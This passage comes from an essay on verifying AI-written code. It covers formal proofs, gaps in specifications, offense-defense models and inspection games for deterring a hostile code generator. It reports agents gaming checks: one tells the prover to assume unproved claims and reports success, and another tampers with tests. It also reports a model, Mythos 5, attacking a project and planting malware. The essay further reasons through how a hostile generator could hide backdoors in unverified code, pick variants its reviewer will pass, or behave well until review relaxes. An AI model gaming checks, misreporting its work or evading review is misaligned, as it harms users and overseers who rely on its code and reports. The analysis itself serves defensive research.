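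Proof size may be the next difficulty. One project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. If memory use grew in proportion to the number of lines, con-leche would need nearly 3,000 gigabytes for a billion lines, compared with about 50 for the Riemann proof. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale that far and that his team is working on checking large projects piece by piece.

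Every known attack on Lean's kernels has been a test that someone asked for. In *Riemann con leche* (3 December 2026), Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. He is well placed to hear of such cases but may have missed some. Agents do cheat when a check is easier to get around. The Qwen Team, for example, saw its models tamper with tests.

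### What AI-written verified software costs

Proof has been too expensive for most software projects. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how much cheaper AI agents can make it. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, had agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The software included encryption routines, the protocols that protect web and remote-login connections, and a messaging client.

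A tool called GNATprove works out what must be true for the code to be safe or correct, and passes each claim to automatic provers. If a claim can't be proved, GNATprove reports where the problem is, often with an input that would cause a failure, and the agent tries again. The finished collection had about 78,000 lines of code and 49,280 proved claims. The supervisor chose the general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

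Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable work by hand. The estimate is based on a single comparison, which Philipp calls illustrative, involving FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable version, while the agent needed six hours of supervision, a ratio of 40. Counting review and the preparation of the agent's instructions lowers the ratio to about 20. FrodoKEM and two of the other projects together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

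The older verified systems were much more ambitious. Specialist teams spent years on HACL*, a cryptographic library now used in Firefox and the Linux kernel. seL4, the core of an operating system, also took years. Its proof shows that the whole core meets its specification, a property called functional correctness. Philipp's agents proved this for some basic routines, such as AES encryption. For the newer encryption methods and all the communication protocols, they proved only the absence of run-time errors, such as reading outside the permitted memory. A program without such errors can still compute the wrong thing, so the saving of 20 to 40 times can't be carried over to a system like seL4.

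Philipp's results also require trusting more software than Lean proofs do. Most of them depend on GNATprove and several automatic provers being correct, and no small kernel rechecks their work. For a few claims that the automatic provers could not handle, the agent wrote proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant that has such a kernel.

### Defects that got past the proofs

Philipp found defects in code that had passed every proof. In FrodoKEM, one routine always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. The standard's published test cases for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In the remote-login software, the agent swapped the order of two items used to make encryption keys. The opening exchange with another program succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed. Nobody had specified their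 order, so the proofs did not cover it.

The agent also cheated. When it could not prove some claims about another encryption routine, it told the prover to assume them and then reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp added a rule against it. The agent later excluded code from proof in many places instead. Philipp could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs them. In both cases the agent reduced what it had to prove, which was much easier than finding a bug in the prover. Reviewers should probably expect more cheating of this kind than attacks on kernels, and they can catch much of it by listing every assumption and exclusion.

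A similar case is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved, among other things, that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. De Moura presented the result in March 2026 as code proved correct "for every possible input", but that proof covers only data smaller than a gigabyte.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher had Claude look for flaws in a verified program, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on learning that the code was verified. Claude ran the program on generated inputs more than 105 million times in about 19 hours. It found no memory flaws in the verified code, which is a very good result for this kind of software, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime that affected every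 version of Lean 4 up to then. The other was in the part that reads archive files, which a malformed file could crash. The agents had proved nothing about that part.

The proofs were correct for the code they covered, but users run the whole program, and this difference can lead to disputes. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that use formal verification, while the libraries' makers reply that nobody has found a bug in the verified code.

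A hostile generator would have every reason to put its backdoor in code the proof doesn't cover, but reviewers can see which code that is. If proofs cover 95% of a 100,000-line program, people have 5,000 lines left to read, along with the specification and the list of assumptions. With the effort needed to read the whole program, they could spend twenty times as long on each of those lines, although the generator would also be able to predict which lines they would read.

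### What a specification can leave out

The main objection to relying on proof is that somebody has to write the specification and may leave out something important. The rule for the midpoint function, for example, requires only that the result lie between *a* and *b*, so a function that always returned *a* would pass. A better specification requires the result to equal (*a* + *b*)/2, rounded down, with the sum computed exactly. That determines which number the function returns, but several other things can still go wrong.

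A proof that a program gives the right answers doesn't show whether its timing leaks secrets. Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right, so an attacker can guess the password one letter at a time. Philipp's team tested its encryption code for such leaks with two measuring tools but could not prove that there were none.

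Philipp's proofs are about the source code, so an error in the unverified compiler or in the processor could also break a program whose proof is correct.

Human intent is the hardest thing to capture in a specification. Anthropic defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work. Its *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A shop's software might let a customer use the same refund code twice. If the specification doesn't say that a code works only once, a proof that the software meets it can be correct even though the bug remains.

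The danger grows if the generator also writes the specification, as Philipp's agents usually did. A hostile generator could leave a gap where it wanted to put a backdoor. A person would then have to find what is missing from a page of formal statements, which may be harder than noticing something wrong in code.

### How far the objection can be answered

A specification can be far shorter than the proof or code that must satisfy it. People read one line and some trusted definitions instead of 17 million lines of proof. Even when the specification runs to hundreds of lines, a team can still read it many times and have a person write it. In one example from Philipp's collection, a human wrote both the code and the specification for a data structure.

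Some properties can also be specified without knowing what a program is for. For example, no program should write outside its own memory, so the same requirement can apply to millions of programs. Memory errors have been among the most common serious flaws in browsers and operating systems, and a proof can rule them out even if nobody can say exactly what the browser should do.

People can test a specification before they rely on it. For the midpoint function, they could pick the numbers 2 and 6 and check which results the specification allows. The first version allows 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so it is too loose, while the better version allows only 4. A generator could help by searching for absurd programs that a specification would accept, and people could check each one themselves. Such tests catch only omissions that people recognise when they see an example.

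Philipp relies on several layers of checking. Published test cases caught the FrodoKEM defect, and a connection to independently written software caught the swapped items. Neither check depended on the agent's reading of the standard. He also recommends that standards bodies publish their specifications in machine-checkable form, which would have turned both defects into failed proofs. A pass-or-fail test can check a timing requirement even if the requirement can't yet be stated as a theorem.

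Omissions are also a problem for every other kind of review. A tester or AI reviewer who doesn't know that refund codes work only once will miss that flaw too. But a human reader, unlike a proof checker, may notice something odd without being told to look for it. This is a good reason to keep ordinary review for code that has passed a proof, especially if a hostile generator could have searched for harm that the specification permits.

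### Where usable specifications exist today

Specifications work best for software whose purpose is already mathematical. Basic encryption routines have exact public standards with test cases. A compression program has to give back what went in, a data structure has to keep what people store in it, and a program that reads certificates has to follow a published format. Compilers also qualify, because the translated program should behave like the original. Researchers testing CompCert, a largely verified compiler, found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages but some in an unverified part. Proof checkers are also a good case, as con-leche shows.

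For communication protocols, Philipp's agents could prove that their code would not crash or misuse memory, but they could not prove that an eavesdropper could learn nothing from the exchange. Specialised tools exist for proving the latter, and he plans to add one.

Much less can be proved about ordinary applications. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site written entirely in Lean and built to pass a standard set of tests. Leangineering proved only a few properties and relied on the tests for the rest, and says such an app can "partly" be correct by construction. There is still no formal way to state that an interface is pleasant to use, or that a research script measures what the researcher meant it to. Much of the code that AI now writes is of this kind.

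## Which side gains as both grow stronger

Most software has no full specification, so people and AI systems will still have to search it for flaws. These reviewers will improve, but so will the code generators, and it isn't obvious which side that favours. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this question for conflicts in general. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

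### Why attack can gain first and defence later

A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little, because an invader can go around the wall. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader has to break through. Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line. France did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany planned its invasion to exploit the gap.

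Their model of software works in a similar way. A program contains *N* vulnerabilities, and the attacker wants zero-days, meaning vulnerabilities that the defenders have not found. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defenders *D*, measured so that one unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. The expected number of zero-days is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The expected number of zero-days is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defenders have missed. With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one vulnerability, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten.

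The effort an attacker needs also rises steeply as the defenders get close to finding every vulnerability. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs two units of effort if the defenders have found five of the ten vulnerabilities, but ten units if they have found nine. A superintelligent attacker might easily find all ten, but it could use only the ones the defenders had missed. In this model, even an attacker with an enormous lead would have five zero-days if the defenders had found half of the vulnerabilities, and none if they had found them all.

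The model also shows how Eric Rescorla and Mozilla could both be right about bug-hunting. If a program has 10,000 vulnerabilities and defenders fix ten, the attacker's expected haul falls by only 0.1%, so the work hardly seems worthwhile. If only ten vulnerabilities are left and defenders fix nine, the expected haul falls by 90%.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume for simplicity that the two sides discover vulnerabilities independently, that nobody adds new ones, and that the number discovered grows in proportion to effort until none remain. They find that the pattern still holds if later discoveries take more effort or if the two sides tend to find the same flaws. Overlap helps the defenders because a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero-day.

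More generally, four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern:

- An attack fails at any point that the defenders have fully covered.
- With enough investment, the defenders can fully cover every point.
- Before then, they leave gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points.

Software seems to meet the first condition unusually well. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, from Schneier on Security, points out that defenders who find a vulnerability can patch it and deny it to attackers forever. But the model counts a flaw as fixed once defenders find it, when they still have to patch it. Suppose each side finds eight of ten vulnerabilities and the defenders fix only one of their eight, which is close to the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that had a patch by November. The attacker can then expect 7.2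 usable flaws, instead of 1.6 if the defenders had fixed all eight. While repairs lag this far behind, better bug-finding tools may help attackers more than defenders.

### Old flaws and new ones

The second condition is more doubtful when the generator keeps writing new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe's own counterexample is missile defence. If an attacker fires *A* missiles and the defenders fire *D* interceptors, divided evenly, the expected number of hits is

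*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Here *P* is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and *Q* is the chance that a missile that gets through hits the target. Doubling both sides' missiles doubles the hits at any scale, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors.

Reviewing new code is probably closer to missile defence than to clearing old bugs, since each hostile change must be intercepted separately. Suppose each review catches 90% of hostile changes, each change gets two independent reviews, and every flaw that gets through does harm. Out of 100 hostile changes, one gets through. If the number of hostile changes grows 45 times, as the amount of code an Anthropic engineer merges per day has since 2024, 45 get through.

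The defenders can respond with more reviews per change. With four independent reviews, only one hostile change in 10,000 gets through, or an average of 0.45 out of 4,500. Giving 45 times as many changes twice as many reviews each is 90 times as much work, which AI reviewers might manage. But if one hostile change in 100 exploits a blind spot that all the reviewers share, 45 still get through however many reviews the defenders add, so shared blind spots matter more here than the reviewing workload.

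This also means that defenders benefit less from overlapping discoveries when flaws are planted deliberately. If attackers and defenders search old code with similar models, they find the same accidental flaws, and the defenders can remove them. But a generator that plants a flaw does not have to search for it, so a similar reviewer gains no such advantage and may have the same blind spots.

For accidental flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to have a decisive advantage in the long run if their tools can find a large majority of the vulnerabilities in their systems faster than new ones appear. We can't tell from the Backdoor Code game whether the same will happen for planted flaws, because attackers in the game improved steeply as models grew stronger mainly by learning to write backdoors that worked.

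### Deterring the generator

Reviewers who can't catch every planted flaw may still discourage the generator from planting any. Game theorists have studied this sort of deterrence since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on treaty inspections. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as one in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping to an obligation it may want to break.

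Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the example of ticket inspectors in Munich. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60 (invented figures), a passenger who meets an inspector on one trip in 20 pays the same on average with or without a ticket. If checks are more frequent, buying a ticket is cheaper.

The arms-control version has the same logic. Suppose that a state gets nothing extra for keeping a treaty, gains *b* from a violation that nobody detects, and loses *c* if the inspector catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, a violation is worth

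(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*

on average. This is negative, and the state does better to comply, when

*p* > *b*/(*b* + *c*)

If the generator gains *b* = 1 from a planted flaw that reviewers miss and loses *c* = 9 from one they catch, a detection chance above 10% is enough to deter it. If *b* is 9 and *c* is 1, the chance has to be above 90%. Reviewers would need a recall of about 99.99% to be 99% sure of stopping all of 100 planted flaws, but in the first case a recall of just over 10% might deter the generator from planting any.

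False alarms complicate this if they harm both sides. An inspector who is sure that a state is complying would rather not inspect, since inspections can then produce only false alarms. But a state that expects no inspections would rather cheat. Avenhaus shows that consistent compliance is then no longer an equilibrium (an outcome in which neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour).

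The solution is for the inspector to commit credibly in advance to inspecting every time, strictly enough to make cheating unprofitable, even though this causes some false alarms. This is an argument against relaxing code review after a long run of clean results. If a laboratory cuts back its checks whenever its generator has behaved well for a year, a hostile generator has a good reason to behave well for that long and cheat afterward.

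Avenhaus also notes that inspectors should put more effort where a violation is more profitable, and should expect violations to concentrate there. That supports stricter review of login code than of research notebooks. Habitual fare-dodgers in Munich often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. Deterrence likewise reveals little about a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, and Claude Opus 5.5 showed signs of such suspicion in AISI's replays.

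In another of Avenhaus's models, a violator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected, but a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find it. If the penalty exceeds a whole year's gain, a potential violator complies even without earlier checks. Searching old code again with each new AI model could work like that final inspection if it reliably found backdoors before attackers had benefited from them.

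### What being caught costs an AI system

People can retrain, restrict or delete an AI system, but it is much less clear that any of this would count as a loss to the system. Someone who spends two years building a false identity loses that work when a maintainer exposes it. A copy of a model that will stop running in an hour may have nothing comparable to lose, unless it cares about other copies or some longer-term aim. Losing a GitHub account did not stop the agent that attacked myNetwork.

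A system with more power would have more to lose. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote *My response to AI 2027* (2025) in reply to a scenario in which a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with people's, kills nearly everyone. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. By the same reasoning, a model that expects its makers to replace it soon might be harder to deter, because it would lose its position anyway.

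Deterrence also depends on what people do after they find a flaw. In the comments under Daniel Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that an AI that holds back useful work risks being caught, and that people could then train the behaviour away, perhaps along with the misalignment behind it. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, doubts that a company's staff would agree on what they had seen. He expects that some would call it hostile, others would think it reasonable, and the company would carry on.

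A planted flaw that passes for a mistake creates this difficulty. Suppose the penalty is 9 when people prove that a flaw was deliberate, but they can prove it for only one in ten of the flaws they detect. The average penalty for a detected flaw is then 0.9, and with *b* at 1 the threshold rises from 10% to about 53%. With no penalty, planting the flaw is the better choice unless detection is certain.

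The calculation also assumes that the generator estimates its gains and risks sensibly. Mythos 5 attacked myNetwork because it wrongly believed that this would get it the flag. No penalty reliably deters a system that misjudges what it stands to gain, or that convinces itself that the people it harms aren't real.

If the reviewers can't reach the threshold, the generator in the model plants flaws whenever it can. Reviewers who catch 60% still stop 60% of the attempts, but they no longer reduce the number of attempts. They could then try to lower the threshold by reducing the generator's gain, *b*, or raising its penalty, *c*. With *b* at 9 and *c* at 1, halving the gain, perhaps by limiting what any one program can reach, lowers the threshold from 90% to 82%. Raising the penalty to 9 and leaving the gain unchanged lowers it to 50%. It would therefore be valuable to treat every serious flaw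 as possibly deliberate until someone has investigated it, even though most investigations would end in an innocent explanation.

Recent game theory about AI oversight doesn't fill this gap. Overman and Bayati (2025) prove in *The Oversight Game* that under certain conditions an AI's gains from acting more independently can't harm the person overseeing it. But they designed the model for cooperative systems, and the person can intervene only when the AI asks for help, which a hostile generator would not do.

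### Whether checking is easier than producing

An older dispute underlies these models, over whether people can judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields. His examples include smartphones, which are far easier to compare than to build, and sports, where ordinary spectators can recognise a great player.

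His most quantitative example comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet in an experiment where separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong.

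Leike's example from computer science is better. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Showing that a program has a backdoor is one such problem, because anyone who has the input that triggers it can run the program and see. Reviewers have no such easy way to check that a program has no backdoor unless its author supplies a proof. The example therefore supports asking the generator for proofs more than it supports trusting reviewers who have looked and found nothing.

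Leike himself named the main exception, which is that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. If reviewers can't safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Reviewers could do this for small, critical components, but hardly for everything a laboratory merges in a day.

The best reply to the general argument is that a capable generator can choose what the reviewer sees. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of flawed programs, and a generator can predict the reviewer's verdicts. If the generator considers 500 flawed versions and the verdicts are independent, the chance that the reviewer would approve at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The generator can then submit a version it expects to pass, so even a reviewer that rarely errs on ordinary code can be wrong about nearly all the code it gets from this generator.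 This matters little for formal proofs, because the checker makes almost no mistakes to exploit, but it matters a great deal when the reviewer has to judge whether code looks reasonable.

Leike was more optimistic about current models in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), but said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what the models produced. Once models do things that people no longer understand, he expects that many current methods won't work the same way. Under his plan, researchers would build a system about as good as themselves at alignment research, check its work while they still can, and have it solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence, so people wouldn't have to check the superintelligence directly.

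A reader commenting under that post objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while a research effort run by one model, or a few related ones, would make the same mistakes everywhere. Many of those mistakes would be small judgements scattered through the work, such as what to plot or which result to follow up, so nobody could check them separately. The evidence on shared errors supports this objection to some extent.

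A later incident has also weakened one of Leike's reasons for optimism. He wrote that misbehaviour by agents on one kind of test had fallen to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Six months later, Mythos 5 tried to get malware into a stranger's project. The tests evidently didn't cover this kind of behaviour, though they may have been quite accurate about what they did cover.

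### Whether people can vet a superintelligence at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, thinks that careful reviewers would fail too. He argues that the most valuable work from such a system would have consequences people could not have foreseen, so they can't check those consequences by inspecting the work. He thinks they also can't learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure could be fatal. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that every verifier could itself be wrong and needs checking in turn, so the process never ends in certainty.

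People checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, which is a good answer to the broadest version of Yudkowsky's claim. But *Asking the Right Question* (2026) warns that people can still go wrong by reading a proof's statement, definitions and assumptions carelessly.

Yudkowsky can fairly reply that a program, unlike a theorem, acts on the world, and that whatever its specification leaves out may be as hard to foresee as he claims. So his argument is weak for a sorting function but much stronger for a system that manages a company's money.

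Yampolskiy's point is correct, but stability as defined at the start requires only a low chance of failure. Lean's soundness bugs show that the chain of checkers has flaws in practice, and that people can find and repair them, provided they find them before an attacker does.

Several critics accept the danger but dispute Yudkowsky's confidence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects the argument that it is more than 98% likely. Lawfare says, in an article on the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that their case depends on open questions, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed. Code review matters here because an AI that can't get backdoors into important systems has fewer ways to succeed.

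### Whether cyber defence wins in the end

Buterin expects computer security to eventually favour defence strongly. He accepts that a superintelligent bug-finder would uncover many flaws if only the attacker had it. But if everyone has good tools for finding bugs and proving code correct, developers can run them on each change and remove the flaws before release. His conclusion resembles Mozilla's, although he relies more on formal proof, sandboxes and minimising the code that people have to trust.

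Buterin expects some bugs to survive because it is difficult to state what people want, and others to survive in software where security isn't critical, because companies will prefer more features to fewer bugs. He thinks neither kind applies to whether an attacker can take full control of a system that keeps people alive. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey by an AI research tool, which is weak support for a prediction about which side will eventually win.

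The line between critical and unimportant software is also harder to draw than he suggests. Few people would have called a compression library critical to security before the XZ Utils backdoor. Isolating programs from one another would help a good deal by limiting how far a flaw in one could do damage, but someone has to notice all the connections between them first.

He has a better argument for readers who already believe in superintelligence. If 100 million superintelligent copies working at 2,400 times human speed couldn't produce code without such flaws, then superintelligence would be less powerful than the scenario assumes. This shows that secure code should become possible, though the copies might not choose to write it for us.

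That is the main objection in the replies to his essay. Abram Demski points out that AI would build the defensive tools, and that if the best systems were all on the same side, they could fail to build them or build poor ones. Many AI companies might not help, because they train their models with similar methods and data. Thane Ruthenis adds that even mathematically verifiable tools might exploit bugs in the proof checkers or lead people to misunderstand what the tools did.

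Buterin partly anticipates this in his essay. He says defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, which is why he wants capable AI to be widely available. He and his critics therefore agree about more than it first seems, but they differ over whether defenders will have a trustworthy system close enough in capability to the strongest one.

How far a defender can safely lag behind an attacker is uncertain. Kokotajlo fears that a defender six months behind would lose. Davidson thinks six months is tolerable, because an attacker that needs factories and other physical infrastructure would take years to build them. His argument is weaker for code, which can reach millions of computers in a day.

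Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, commented in the same discussion that people rarely build defences ahead of time. He asked why, if defensive AI stays ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Computer security has done better, since Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, though repairs then fell behind. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that finding and patching hundreds of bugs a month cannot be the long-term answer. Galois works on formal verification and so has an interest in promoting that alternative, but Buterin's case also depends more on preventing flaws than on repairing them.

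### The cases side by side

The theories disagree partly because they assume different rules, and the cases in the earlier sections differed in the same ways.

| Case | Who moved last | Could reviewers reject the code or demand proof? | Did errors coincide? | What limited the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | The attacker, until an outsider noticed slow logins | In principle, but the attacker could approve changes | Yes, because distributions relied on the project's own review | Volunteers' time and misplaced trust |
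| myNetwork | The reviewers | They could reject it, and did | No sign of it | Nobody had the job of checking |
| Backdoor Code game | The guard | It could reject anything at no cost | Not measured, but one model gave all five verdicts | The guard could not run the code |
| OpenAI's reviewer | The reviewer | It commented, and people decided | Probably, because the same model wrote and reviewed code | Programmers' tolerance of false alarms |
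| AI bug-hunting | The defenders, with each new model | No, people were already using the code | Partly, as repeated searches found the same bugs | The time needed for repairs |
| Limits on inspection | The author, who can design a program around a fixed checker | Rejecting unclear code avoids most of the limits | Not relevant | Harm that nobody can define, and trained models |
| Riemann proof | The reviewers | They had a full formal proof | Not here, though Lean checkers have shared a bug | Whether the formal statement was the right one |
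| AI-written verified software | The reviewers | They had proofs of some properties | Yes, where the agent misread a standard and also wrote the specification | Whatever the specification left out |

Moving last helped the defenders less than one might expect. In AI bug-hunting, defenders can always search the code again, but they can't refuse code that millions of people already use, so each bug they find adds to the work of maintainers who are already behind. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof also moved last but had no backlog, because nothing depended on the theorem until they accepted it.

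The power to reject helps only if whoever holds it is independent of the author. Jia Tan was an author who had acquired that power, and OpenAI's reviewer shares a model with the generator. An inspection game also requires this independence, which is easy to overlook because the game defines the inspector and the state as separate players. If the generator can influence the reviewers, they no longer control the chance of detection, and neither a higher penalty nor more reviews will reliably deter it.
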